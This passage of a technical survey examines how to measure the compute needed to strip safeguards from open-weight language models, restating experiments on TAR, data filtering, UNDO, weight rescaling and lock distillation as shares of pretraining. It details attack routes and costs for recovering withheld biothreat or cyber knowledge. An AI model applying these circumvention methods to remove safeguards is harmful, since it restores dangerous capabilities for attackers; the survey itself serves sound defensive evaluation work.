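One demanding target is the loss of a comparable model without the safeguard. Loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token, and for a model with filtered training data the natural comparison is an unfiltered model's loss on the dangerous subject. When Sakamoto and colleagues fine-tuned their locked version of Qwen3-0.6B on encyclopaedia text, its best loss was about 2.50. The unlocked model reached that level with 4.8 times fewer tokens and eventually reached about 2.34. An evaluator who set the target at 2.50 would conclude that the lock made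 the attack about five times longer, but would have no finite figure to report for a target of 2.34, because the locked model never reached it. The difference between the two losses might matter little to an attacker in practice. Sakamoto and colleagues also warn that a low loss on harmful text doesn't show that the model's own answers have become more harmful.

A benchmark score is easier to interpret. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) used 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The questions test expert knowledge that is close to the dangerous material, not the material itself. A model could therefore pass the threshold without being much use to anyone building a weapon, and the evaluator would underestimate the compute needed to circumvent the safeguard. The evaluator could also overestimate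 it by waiting for the whole score to recover when an attacker needs help with only one narrow step.

Benchmarks of willingness to help have a different weakness, which is that an attack can make a model agree to everything while ruining its ability to answer. *TamperBench* found that full fine-tuning with no limit on side effects could cut Qwen3-8B's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test from 59% to 18%. It therefore counts an attack as successful only if the model complies more with harmful requests and keeps at least 90% of its original score on that test.

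The most important measure is real uplift, meaning how much further someone gets with a dangerous task by using the tampered model. Measuring it takes human trials or expert grading of long answers, which are too slow to repeat for hundreds of attack settings. In practice, an evaluator has to search with a quick score and keep the slower tests for the few most promising results. Recording the score throughout the attack also lets readers apply their own thresholds. *TamperTest* tracks the model this way during fine-tuning and combines the measurements into a single index.

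### Searches, failures, data and labour

Fine-tuning has many settings, such as how large each adjustment to the weights is, and a poor choice can make an attack fail. *TamperBench* ran 40 trials for each pairing of a model and an attack and kept the most harmful result that met its condition on general ability. If the successful run takes 0.01% of pretraining compute and each of the other trials takes the same amount, the whole search takes 0.4%. Repeating the search for all nine attacks takes 3.6%.

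Sakamoto and colleagues argue that the ratio should include the compute used to search for attack settings, because an attacker who doesn't know the right settings has to find them. That is correct for the first attacker. Once someone publishes working settings, the next attacker needs only a single run, so 0.01% is the relevant figure for a model that stays available for years. If an evaluator reports the ratio both with and without the search, readers can judge for themselves how soon working settings will spread.

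Results also vary with the seed, a number that determines random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. *Representation Noising* (2024) reports that a defence called RepNoise held for up to three passes through the attack data with one seed but failed within one pass with another. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) later compared RepNoise with another defence, BECON, using three seeds and a score on which higher means more harmful. In one set-up, RepNoise scored 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9, while BECON scored between 24.6 and 27.5. RepNoise looked better with the first seed and clearly worse with the other two.

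If an attack succeeds one time in three, the attacker needs three runs on average, so the expected compute is three times that of a single run. An evaluator who tries a single seed may report that the defence held, although an attacker could beat it by trying again.

A FLOP count doesn't include the data and expertise an attack requires. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether obtaining training data is a meaningful obstacle. Sakamoto and colleagues found that the choice of text had some effect when they tried to undo their lock. With the same compute, error was lowest with the texts used to build the lock and higher with ordinary web text, especially uncleaned text. This matters for evaluators who work for the developer, since they may have data that an attacker lacks.

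Labour can easily cost more than computation. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts a 10,000-step attack on a fairly small model at about $200, less than a day's pay for many engineers. A ratio in dollars can include wages and data, but then the denominator must include the developer's too. According to the post, nobody has rigorously studied how the number of steps needed changes with the size of the model. An evaluator therefore can't safely assume that a ratio measured on a small model holds for a large one.

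### Why a measured cost is only an upper bound

A successful attack sets only an upper bound on the compute needed to defeat a safeguard, because an untested attack may always need less. If the successful attack that used the least compute in a test took 0.5% of pretraining compute, the minimum is at most 0.5%, provided that the evaluator counted all the compute the attack used and the attack actually recovered the capability.

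A test in which every attack fails gives even less information. Suppose an evaluator uses 1% of pretraining compute on each of ten attacks and none succeeds. This shows that those ten attacks, with those settings, need more than 1%, but an eleventh might need less. Passing a 1% threshold is therefore only provisional, although a single successful attack using less than 1% is enough to show that a safeguard fails it.

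The untested attack may not require fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete standard, because people who run a model themselves may not need to change its weights. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* reports that two methods that need very little compute raised success rates against such defences from under 10% to between 16% and 97%.

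### Durability claims under later testing

Tamirisa and colleagues developed one of the best-known defences, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). It starts from a model that already has a safeguard and repeatedly simulates attacks on it. In each round, the algorithm fine-tunes the model for several steps as an attacker would, measures how well the attack worked, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would work less well. With one measure of attack success, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered, while another measure led it to disrupt the whole simulated attack.

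Tamirisa and colleagues assumed that attackers would not spend "a significant fraction" of pretraining compute, since they could then train their own model. The ratio is based on the same reasoning, but they specified no fraction and stated their limits in training steps. They tested TAR against up to 28 attacks, some as long as 5,000 steps, and wrote in the 2024 abstract that attackers could not remove the safeguards even after thousands of steps. In the 2025 conference version, Tamirisa and colleagues (2025) changed "thousands" to "hundreds" and replaced the statement that tamper resistance was a tractable problem with the weaker one that progress was possible.

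In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) examined claims of this kind through several case studies and cautioned against relying too heavily on the available methods. Sakamoto and colleagues summarise the finding as that simple changes to an attack's settings are enough to break existing defences. Casper and colleagues cite the same work for the related point that defences which survive repeated fine-tuning tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

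*TamperBench* tested 21 models of up to 8 billion parameters, including five with added defences. It scored their answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how compliant, specific and convincing they were. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack that reduced its general ability by no more than a tenth. One attack was the most harmful for 14 of the models, but an evaluator who ran only that attack would have underestimated the danger for the other seven.

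TAR was a partial exception. It lowered the worst score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12, but the defended model answered only about 18% of general knowledge and reasoning questions correctly before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended one. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. A safeguard can always increase the compute an attack needs by making the model worse, so the compute figure means little without the defended model's general scores.

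The strength of the test attack made just as much difference. *TamperBench* tuned another defence, Booster, against a deliberately weak attack of at most 64 steps, and Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after that attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. After the full-strength version of the attack, the scores for every defence in the comparison were still 0.82 or higher. *TamperBench* measures how harmful a model becomes, not how much compute the attack took, so these results do not convert directly into ratios of attack compute to pretraining compute. They do show that an evaluator who tested only the weak attack could easily have reported a high ratio for Booster.

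### Removing information does not guarantee slow recovery

If testing can't establish the minimum compute an attack needs, a theoretical argument might. However, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) showed that proving a model lacks some knowledge does not prove that an attacker would take a long time to restore it.

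The proof uses a very small model. The input is either +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the same number. The model multiplies its input by a single weight, *a*, so it is always right when *a* = 1. The developer releases it with *a* = 0, so it outputs 0 for every input, which gives no information about the correct answer. The squared error, halved as is customary, is ½(*a* − 1)², and its slope at *a* = 0 is −1. Gradient descent, the standard training method, subtracts the step size times the slope from the weight. With a step size of 1, a single update changes the weight to 0 − 1 × (−1) = 1, which makes the model always right.

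Recovery is fast because the input already contains everything the task needs, and the model only has to connect it to the output. A language model that has never seen a text on biological weapons may likewise have learned enough general biology to pick up the subject quickly. The toy model doesn't show that this happens in practice, but it rules out any general guarantee of durability based only on the absence of information.

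Rosati and colleagues also showed that the scaling of a model's weights can change how fast it recovers, even when its outputs stay the same. Suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights. Weights of 2 and 3 give the same output as weights of 1 and 6, but adding 0.1 to the first weight raises the product by 0.3 in the first case and by 0.6 in the second. Large models contain many such pairs, so anyone can rescale them to make later training faster or slower without changing the model's answers. Rescaling takes one pass over the affected weights and no training.

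They tried this on the filtered and unfiltered models of O'Brien and colleagues. After 293 updates on biology questions, the unfiltered model answered 68.9% of its training questions correctly and the filtered one 58.5%. Rescaling raised the filtered model's score to 69.3%. Rescaling the unfiltered model instead made it learn more slowly than the unrescaled filtered model, with a median of 225 updates to reach 60% compared with 150. In a separate test on a very small language model after unlearning, rescaling cut recovery from 280 steps to 25.

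The evidence from Rosati and colleagues does not fully support their conclusion that the filtered model's durability is simply an artefact of how its weights were represented. The attacks were short, each comparison on the large models used three seeds, and the mathematics applies exactly only to plain gradient descent, so other training methods need separate analysis. On questions outside the training set, the rescaled filtered model reached 54.0%, still below the unfiltered model's 60.0%, although the ranges overlap. Even so, an evaluator who tests a filtered model only in its released form omits rescaling, which takes almost no compute and could shorten the attack.

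### When tokens, FLOP and time disagree

The ratio has no units, but it still depends on which unit the evaluator measured before dividing. The choice of unit matters unusually much for the lock that Sakamoto and colleagues developed at Apple, which replaces certain blocks in a finished model with long chains of thin layers. These layers give nearly the same outputs with about the same number of parameters, but they slow down all fine-tuning, whether harmless or harmful. Someone who only runs the model can discard each layer's results once the next layer has used them, but someone who trains it has to store those results or calculate them again. Chips also handle long chains of small operations inefficiently.

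In one test, they fine-tuned locked and unlocked models on mathematical reasoning and compared the resources each needed to reach the same loss. The table gives the locked model's use as a multiple of the unlocked model's. The FLOP column assumes that only the locked model has to repeat calculations, so it uses 8 operations per parameter per token while the unlocked model uses 6.

| Model size | Tokens | FLOP | Wall-clock time |
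|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.8 | 2.4 | 47.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.7 | 2.3 | 28.8 |
| 8 billion | 1.6 | 2.1 | 28.0 |

Because both models ran on the same hardware, the last column is also a ratio of GPU-hours. Suppose an attack on the unlocked 0.6-billion-parameter model takes 0.1% of pretraining compute, whether measured in FLOP or in GPU-hours. The developer adds the lock after pretraining, so the denominator stays the same. The attack on the locked model then takes 0.24% in FLOP and 4.8% in GPU-hours. With a threshold of 1%, the safeguard passes if compute is measured in GPU-hours but fails if it is measured in FLOP.

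Researchers disagree about whether to measure attacks in FLOP or GPU-hours. Ehghaghi and colleagues favour FLOP because the choice of chip and software can change running time by orders of magnitude without making an attack any harder. Sakamoto and colleagues define the strength of a lock in GPU-hours because that is what an attacker pays for. They treat their FLOP figures as a minimum and their timings as a maximum, because the timings come from unoptimised software that an attacker could improve. They argue, however, that such improvements will always benefit training the locked model less than running it.

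An attacker can also avoid the slow training by first undoing the lock. They do this by distilling the locked model into an ordinary one, using the locked model only to produce outputs. The estimate of 7.5×10^18 FLOP is for this route, and is about 50 times the compute of one ordinary fine-tuning run. It omits the compute for producing the locked model's outputs because an attacker can store and reuse them. An attacker who distills only once still has to produce them, which adds about 3×10^18 FLOP by the standard formula, or roughly 40%. Undoing the lock takes too much compute to be worthwhile for a single task, but the attacker can then fine-tune the unlocked copy at normal speed as often as they like, or give it to others.

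## Published experiments restated as fractions of pretraining

Few researchers state the size of an attack as a share of pretraining compute, but several have published enough detail to calculate it. Attacks in recent experiments range from about 0.0005% to 2% of pretraining compute. Much of that range comes from differences between the tests, such as how long the researchers pretrained their models and what they counted as success.

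### Filtering biothreat text from a 6.9-billion-parameter model

O'Brien and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments. They trained several versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, one on unfiltered text and the others on text without the documents they had flagged as related to biological threats. Every version processed 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of a mixture richer in science and question-answering. The filtered datasets were smaller, so the researchers repeated a little of the text to reach the same total of 550 billion tokens.

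The main attack fine-tuned the models on 24,453 biology papers that other researchers had selected as close to weapons-related knowledge. Two passes through the papers took 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Two of the four runs adjusted every weight, and two used LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights. The filtered models withstood the whole attack. Circuit breaking, the unlearning method described earlier, lasted less than a tenth as long, and even fine-tuning on harmless encyclopaedia articles quickly undid it.

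The team measured success with multiple-choice questions, which turned out to be easy to guess without knowing the subject. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, against 25% for random guessing, and three other models could answer 405 of the questions from the options alone. The team dropped those and kept 868. On these, the unfiltered model scored 43% before any attack and the filtered ones scored between 34% and 37%. In a harder format, where the model rates each answer without seeing the others, the unfiltered model scored 36% and the filtered ones scored about the same as random guessing.

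The attack therefore had to restore only about 6 to 12 percentage points. The unfiltered model itself knew little, because the team stopped training it once it could answer half of the original question set. Results from models this weak cannot show whether expert-level knowledge would take more or less fine-tuning to restore.

A far smaller attack left the weights alone and added a disturbance to the model's internal activity, which O'Brien and colleagues tuned over 64 steps of 16 prompts each. If the prompts averaged 500 tokens, that is about half a million tokens, or 0.0001% of pretraining. The attack was surprisingly effective at raising scores on the multiple-choice questions but failed in the harder format, and they suspect that it taught the model general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. If so, it recovered no dangerous knowledge. An evaluator who used only the multiple-choice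 format could have reported a fraction of pretraining about 600 times smaller than the main attack suggests.

Filtered models can still use missing information that an attacker puts in the prompt, such as a paper's abstract. Adding circuit breaking blocked this, but fine-tuning combined with supplied text defeated every safeguard the team tried. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model may add little. Casper and colleagues are less sure, because human experts are better than novices at finding answers online and the same may be true of models. They knew of no direct test of this in large models. The ratios below cover only the compute needed to put the knowledge back into the weights.

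### The same attack in FLOP, GPU-hours and dollars

The attack used 305 million tokens, which is 0.055% of the 550 billion used in pretraining. The standard formula of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives the same share, with about 1.3×10^19 FLOP for an attack that updates all the weights and 2.3×10^22 for pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues report a higher pretraining figure of 3.14×10^22 FLOP, or about 8.3 per parameter per token, mostly because they counted repeated calculations. Dividing the formula's attack figure by their pretraining figure would give 0.04%, but that would mix two ways of counting.

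The share is four times higher when measured in GPU-hours. Pretraining one model took about 15,600 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or five days on 128 of them. The attack took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, or 34 GPU-hours, which is 0.22% of the pretraining total. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but about the same arithmetic speed, so the chips don't explain the gap. Pretraining ran at 56% of the chips' theoretical speed, while the attack ran at about 10% by the standard formula. Small batches or pauses for testing may explain the attack's lower efficiency. An attacker who matched the efficiency of pretraining would need about 9 GPU-hours.

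This difference in efficiency helps explain why two published cost estimates differ. Casper and colleagues estimate that attacks of thousands of steps cost "tens of dollars", while another estimate for this 10,000-step attack is about $200. If renting a GPU costs $3 per hour, the attack costs about $26 at pretraining efficiency and about $100 as the team ran it. At $6 per hour, the team's 34 GPU-hours cost about $200. Both estimates are therefore reasonable for a single run. Casper and colleagues also suggest that such an attack may take only minutes, but even 1,000 steps took nearly two hours on this hardware. To finish in minutes, an attacker would need more chips or much better software.

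At $3 per GPU-hour, pretraining one of these models costs about $47,000. The project's $476,000 computing contract covered all the pretraining runs, which produced at least four separately pretrained models, so dividing $200 by the whole contract (0.04%) understates the share for any single model.

Data could cost far more than computation. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not a large amount in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run many more. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good training text. The researchers who assembled the biology papers reported spending over $200,000, which also covered similar material on other subjects and the test questions. From this, O'Brien and colleagues infer that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and substantial expert help.

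An attacker who paid $20,000 for data would spend about 43% of the model's training price, compared with 0.055% for computation alone. However, the papers came from PubMed, a public index of medical research, and an attacker wouldn't need to write test questions. Dangerous material might be harder to assemble than these papers, which other researchers chose partly because they are fairly harmless. Little research has examined how the effort put into a dataset relates to the damage it does in fine-tuning.

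Building and running the most thorough version of the filter took the defender 2.6×10^20 FLOP, or 0.83% of pretraining, at least 15 times as much as one attack. The defender can reuse much of that work for later models.

### Initial ignorance and the cost of relearning

O'Brien and colleagues ended their experiment before any attack on the filtered models had succeeded, so their results don't establish how much compute it takes to circumvent the filtering. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) continued each attack until it succeeded. They also trained models of six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and aimed to remove it while keeping related subjects such as biology.

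The experiment compared filtering whole documents with filtering individual tokens. Only 23% of the documents in the data contained no medical tokens, so a document filter either misses many medical passages or discards a lot of harmless text. One version of token filtering, loss masking, lets the model read the medical words but does not train it to predict them. The other, removal, also replaces each medical word with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

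Their best-known figure is a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" for token removal in the largest model. To calculate it, they measured how poorly the filtered model predicted medical text, then used a series of unfiltered models to estimate how much pretraining compute would produce an equally poor result. The estimate was about 1/7,000 of the compute used to pretrain the filtered model.

The models were trained compute-optimally, at about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest processed roughly 36 billion tokens and used 4×10^20 FLOP. One seven-thousandth of that is about 6×10^16 FLOP, enough to train an unfiltered model with only about 22 million parameters. Document filtering produced a slowdown of about 30-fold, which left the largest model as good at medical text as an unfiltered one with about 330 million parameters.

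The 7,000-fold slowdown measures how little medical knowledge the filtered model has before any attack. Its inverse, 0.014%, is the share of pretraining compute needed to train a new model with equally little medical knowledge, not the share needed for an attack. An attacker wants the medical knowledge of the full-sized unfiltered model, and can start from a filtered model that already has knowledge of language and biology.

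To measure how much training relearning took, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on PubMed text until it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did. They tried several learning rates, which set the size of each adjustment to the weights, and kept the one that reached that level in the fewest steps. For comparison, they applied RMU, an unlearning method that pushes the internal activity triggered by unwanted text towards a random direction, to unfiltered models.

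| Safeguard in the 1.8-billion-parameter model | Relearning tokens, as a multiple of those for RMU |
|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Token filtering by loss masking | 3 |
| Token filtering by removal | 13 |

Token removal outperforms document filtering by a factor of more than 200 on the slowdown measure but only about nine on relearning. RMU shows even more clearly that a model that seems to know less can be easier to restore. Before the attack, its error on medical text was three times that of the token-removal model, but it fell steeply within a couple of steps.

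Rathi and Radford plot the compute needed for relearning as a share of pretraining, but give numbers only for the gaps between methods. Their attack used about 41,000 tokens per step, so 100 steps on the largest model took 0.011% of pretraining. An attack would have to last nearly 9,000 steps to reach 1%.

Success meant matching the unfiltered model at predicting the text of medical papers, which may make relearning look easier than it is. Only the attacked model was trained on PubMed papers, while the unfiltered model was trained mainly on educational web pages. Part of the attacked model's improvement could come from learning the style and common vocabulary of medical papers, so it could match the unfiltered model while having learned fewer medical facts.

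### Unlearning followed by distillation

Filtering can't help a developer whose model is already trained. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* tests a fix for this case, starting with an experiment on why ordinary unlearning fails. The researchers trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, treating Korean as the unwanted ability, and a second model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically.

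When fine-tuned on Korean, the bilingual model regained the language much faster than the English-only model. A new model trained from random weights to copy the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Two models can therefore give nearly the same answers while their safeguards take very different amounts of compute to circumvent, because one keeps traces of the ability in its weights.

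The repair, called UNDO, damages those traces in three steps.

1. *Unlearn.* The developer trains the model to perform badly on the unwanted subject. In the main version, the model learns to treat all possible next tokens as about equally likely whenever it reads Korean, while its English stays the same.
2. *Noise.* The developer makes a copy, shrinks all its weights and adds random numbers: new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × β × random number. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.50 becomes 0.20 plus a small random amount. Setting α to 0 leaves the model as it was, while setting both α and β to 1 amounts to starting again from random weights.
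3. *Distill.* The damaged copy trains on the outputs of the unlearned model until it regains at least 95% of that model's ability on the subjects to be kept, or has gone through the pretraining data once.

More noise removes more of the hidden ability but makes the repair longer. At the strongest setting, UNDO was as durable as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% as much compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires labeling all of it.

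The 60% to 80% is the compute the defender uses in addition to training the original model. It does not include the compute an attack needs, so it is not a ratio between the two. It may also understate the defender's compute, because it counts training steps. Running the unlearned model to produce outputs raises the work per step from 6 operations per parameter per token to 8, so 60% to 80% of the steps take 80% to 107% of the compute. The main saving may then be in labelling.

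The attacks lasted 500 steps. For the language model, with 100 million parameters and 2 billion tokens of pretraining, they used about 8 million tokens, or 0.4% of pretraining. A second experiment used a 300-million-parameter model trained on arithmetic, with multiplication and division as the unwanted ability. This model had trained on about 100 million tokens, so an attack of 2 million tokens came to 2%. The researchers tried ten learning rates for each model, so the whole search used about 4% of pretraining for the language model and 20% for the arithmetic model.

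These shares are much larger than the 0.055% in the biothreat-text experiment, although each attack used only about one three-thousandth as much computation. The models were small and their pretraining was short, so even a trivial amount of computation was a noticeable fraction of what pretraining had used.

UNDO did less well on a more realistic model, Google's Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters. The model had been pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, but the researchers could distill on only 300 million, or 0.015%. With α at 0.25, UNDO slowed the return of biological and cybersecurity knowledge, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 55% to 49%. With α at 0.6, the score fell to 25%, no better than guessing. Several older methods had a similar trade-off between durability and general ability. The researchers attribute UNDO's results to the short distillation,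 since the language experiment had needed about 35% of the pretraining data at α = 0.6. For Gemma-2-2B, that would be 700 billion tokens, more than 2,000 times what they used.

Attackers can use noise too. In some of the tests on Gemma-2-2B, the researchers slightly shrank the weights and added a little noise to them before fine-tuning. This extra step takes almost no computation. RepNoise was much weaker against this attack than against the others.

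### How the ratio changes with model size

Developers usually train larger models on more text, so an attack's share of pretraining compute stays level only if the attack's text requirement grows in the same proportion. Rathi and Radford found that the share needed for relearning fell as their models grew. It fell for every safeguard, including filtering, and fastest for the unlearning method RMU. Filtering's advantage over unlearning therefore widened with model size.

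An attack can become more expensive even as its share of pretraining falls. If a model with 700 billion parameters had trained on 14 trillion tokens and the attack still needed 305 million tokens of fine-tuning, it would use 0.002% of pretraining, about one twenty-fifth of the 0.055% for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. But each token would take about 100 times as much computation, so the cost of an efficient run would rise from about $26 to about $2,700. To keep the share at 0.055%, the attack would need nearly 8 billion tokens.

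The newest measurements show the same pattern for a different safeguard. *DETER* (2026) describes a method that suppresses medical knowledge during pretraining. The fine-tuning needed to undo it rose more than fivefold from the smallest model to the largest, which had 1.03 billion parameters. The safeguard became harder to remove in absolute terms, but with compute-optimal training, pretraining compute grows with the square of model size. Over a tenfold range of sizes, pretraining compute would grow 100-fold, so a fivefold rise in attack compute would cut the ratio of attack compute to pretraining compute to a twentieth. If the fivefold rise is in tokens, attack compute would rise 50-fold and the ratio would halve.

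At the largest size, undoing this suppression took 2.09 million tokens of PubMed text, about 20 times as many as undoing filtering (roughly 0.1 million). If the model was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, these attacks were about 0.01% and 0.0005% of pretraining, respectively. Undoing suppression also took nearly 14 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, so RMU held up slightly better than filtering. But Rathi and Radford found RMU slightly worse than document filtering, so the order of the two is uncertain for models of this size.

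Suppression was more durable when it began late in pretraining, but filtering has to begin early. Rathi and Radford found that starting filtering 40% of the way through pretraining made it about ten times less effective on the slowdown measure.

These results don't support a precise forecast for the largest models. A pretraining run of 10^26 FLOP is about 250,000 times as large as the largest one by Rathi and Radford, whose models differed only thirtyfold in parameters. Extrapolating with a power law between model size and the compute an attack needs would require an exponent that these experiments leave uncertain. Leading models also undergo much more training after pretraining, which may change how easily they relearn.

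There are reasons to expect the ratio to keep falling. Larger models usually learn more from each example, and they know more about neighbouring subjects, which could help them reconstruct what a filter removed. Rathi and Radford warn that very capable models might learn a dangerous subject from the few passages that a filter misses, which would make filtering less effective beyond a certain model size. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether larger models will need more extensive filtering.

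Gradient routing is meant to handle such missed passages. During pretraining, it steers what the model learns about an unwanted subject into a separate part of the network. In principle, what the model learns from similar unlabelled text then goes there too. Rathi and Radford describe the method as promising but did not test it, so their results do not show how it compares on the compute needed for relearning.

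The amount of text a filter removes probably also sets a rough ceiling on the ratio. An attacker who had all the removed text could train the finished model on it once, using about the same share of pretraining tokens as the filter took out. O'Brien and colleagues' strictest filter removed 8.4% of web documents, and their loosest removed 0.9%. They did not release the removed text, but the original dataset is public. The ceiling is not exact, because training on the text late might work less well than including it from the start. Still, a filter that removes 0.9% of the data is unlikely to reach a ratio of 10%, and a very precise filter for a narrow subject might never reach 1%.

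### The results on one scale

The table restates the main results as shares of pretraining tokens. The ratios for *DETER* assume 20 pretraining tokens per parameter. Where testing stopped before the safeguard failed, the figure is the size of the attack, not the amount of training needed to defeat the safeguard.

| Safeguard | Parameters | Largest attack | Share of pretraining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
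| Data filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion | 305 million tokens | 0.055% | Testing stopped |
| Circuit breaking (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion | 305 million tokens | Gave way below about 0.006% | Broke |
| Token removal (Rathi and Radford) | 1.8 billion | Continued until success | 13 times the share for RMU | Broke |
| Suppression during pretraining (*DETER*) | 1.03 billion | 2.09 million tokens | 0.01% | Broke |
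| Data filtering (*DETER*) | 1.03 billion | About 0.1 million tokens | 0.0005% | Broke |
| UNDO, Korean (*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*) | 0.1 billion | 8 million tokens | 0.4% | Testing stopped |
| UNDO, arithmetic (*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*) | 0.3 billion | 2 million tokens | 2% | Testing stopped |

The fourth column is not a reliable ranking of the safeguards, because its figures also depend on how much text each model was trained on. The arithmetic model has the highest figure mainly because it was trained on so little. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same attack would have been 0.03% of pretraining. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was trained on much more, about 80 tokens per parameter, and the attack on it would have been 0.22% of pretraining at 20 tokens per parameter.

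The two results for data filtering are even harder to reconcile. Filtered models withstood an attack using 0.055% of pretraining compute in one study, but failed at about a hundredth of that share in the other. Differences in model size and in the filters may explain some of this, but how each study defined a successful attack probably matters more. Matching an unfiltered model's predictions on medical papers may take only a little training on such papers, whereas answering questions about specialised biology requires particular facts. An evaluator who applied a 1% threshold to the medical-paper test would fail a safeguard that might have passed the biology test.

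No model with more than a billion parameters faced an attack close to 1% of pretraining, so it is unknown whether any of their safeguards could meet Anthropic's old threshold against the best attacks. The chip time for such a test would cost little. An attack of 1% on the filtered 6.9-billion-parameter model would take 5.5 billion tokens and about 600 GPU-hours at the speed of the original attack, or roughly $1,800 at $3 per hour. However, the model would have to go through the same 24,453 papers about 36 times, and it would probably learn little from the later passes. A useful test would need far more text on the withheld subject.

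## Comparing the attack with the attacker's other options

A safeguard adds no protection beyond the cost of the attacker's cheapest alternative. If removing the safeguard costs $2 million but an equally useful model without one costs $50,000, a sensible attacker will choose the $50,000 model. The cost ratio doesn't reflect this because its denominator is what the original developer spent.

### Four routes to the same capability

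An attacker who wants a withheld capability can undo the safeguard, train a new model from scratch, distill a stronger model, or adapt another open-weight model that lacks the safeguard. The capability costs the attacker the lowest of these four prices:

attacker's cost = min(undoing the safeguard, training from scratch, distilling a stronger model, adapting another open model)

The first term is the circumvention cost. The lowest of the other three is the replacement cost, which is what it would cost today to get an equally useful model without the safeguard by another route. Here are some invented prices for a model that originally cost $100 million to train:

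| Route | Price today | Share of original training cost |
|---|---|---|
| Undoing the safeguard | $2 million | 2% |
| Training from scratch | $60 million | 60% |
| Distilling a stronger model | $1 million | 1% |
| Adapting another open model | $50,000 | 0.05% |

The attacker pays $50,000 to use a comparable open model, and would pay the same if the cost ratio were 20% or 0.1% instead of 2%. If nobody had released such a model, the attacker would distill one for $1 million. The $2 million cost of removing the safeguard matters only to an attacker who can do neither.

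If a model is protected only by refusal training, the attacker's cheapest option is usually to undo that training, which can cost a few hundred dollars. In that case, a stronger safeguard would help until the cost of circumventing it reached the replacement cost.

How hard each option is also depends on the attacker. A company that owns thousands of chips can consider training from scratch, while a person with a rented GPU can't. An AI company may ban an attacker who tries to distill its model, and if governments monitor large training runs, some attackers could not train from scratch unnoticed, however much they spent. Attackers may also settle for a weaker model if it is much cheaper, so an evaluator has to compare ways of reaching the same stated level of capability.

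### Task blocking

*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) defines a good safeguard partly by the attacker's alternative. Its goal, called task blocking, is to make fine-tuning the model for a harmful task take so many resources that an adversary would rather start from scratch, while keeping the model useful for other tasks. The paper compares the protected model with a randomly initialized one, which has the same structure but random weights, so it has learned nothing.

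They defined the attacker's head start in two ways. The first is for an attacker with only *n* training examples:

data advantage = best score from the pretrained model − best score from the random model

Each "best score" is the attacker's highest score on the harmful task after trying a range of fine-tuning procedures on the *n* examples. The size of that range roughly represents the attacker's resources. Suppose 100 examples bring an ordinary pretrained model to 80% accuracy and a randomly initialized one to 60%. Pretraining then gives the attacker a gain of 20 percentage points. If a protected model reaches only 61%, starting from its weights gains the attacker one point. Henderson and colleagues average the difference between the protected and random models over several values of *n*, and blocking succeeds if the average is zero or less.

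An attacker with plenty of data might be able to teach the task even to a random model. The benefit of pretraining is then the computation it saves in reaching a given performance *p*:

compute advantage = compute to bring the random model to *p* − compute to bring the pretrained model to *p*

The compute advantage is the compute an attacker needs when starting from a random model minus the compute needed when starting from the protected one. If the random model needs 10^22 FLOP and the protected one 2×10^20, the advantage is 9.8×10^21 FLOP, and the protected model needs 2% as much compute as the random one. An advantage of zero corresponds to 100%. The advantage effectively cannot fall below zero, because an attacker can always overwrite the weights with random numbers and start again. Henderson and colleagues point out that attackers could reset parts of a blocked network but would lose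 some of the expensive pretraining.

Meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC) trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks while keeping it good at a desired task. TAR later used the same basic design on much larger models.

The experiment used BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and a collection of professional biographies. The harmful task was to identify a person's gender from the biography, and the desired task was to identify the profession. After 50,000 steps of MLAC, the researchers attacked the model with up to 1,000 steps of fine-tuning. They tried 50 combinations of settings per attack and repeated the search six times with different seeds and examples. They also let the attacker choose settings using the full evaluation set, which a real attacker with little data would not have.

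The blocked model learned to identify gender about as poorly as the random model, no matter how many examples it was given. An older method, which strips information from the model without simulating fine-tuning, had no visible effect. Simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning was enough for the blocked model to withstand attacks many times longer. It also learned the profession task from fewer examples than ordinary BERT-tiny did, although MLAC had already trained it on that task.

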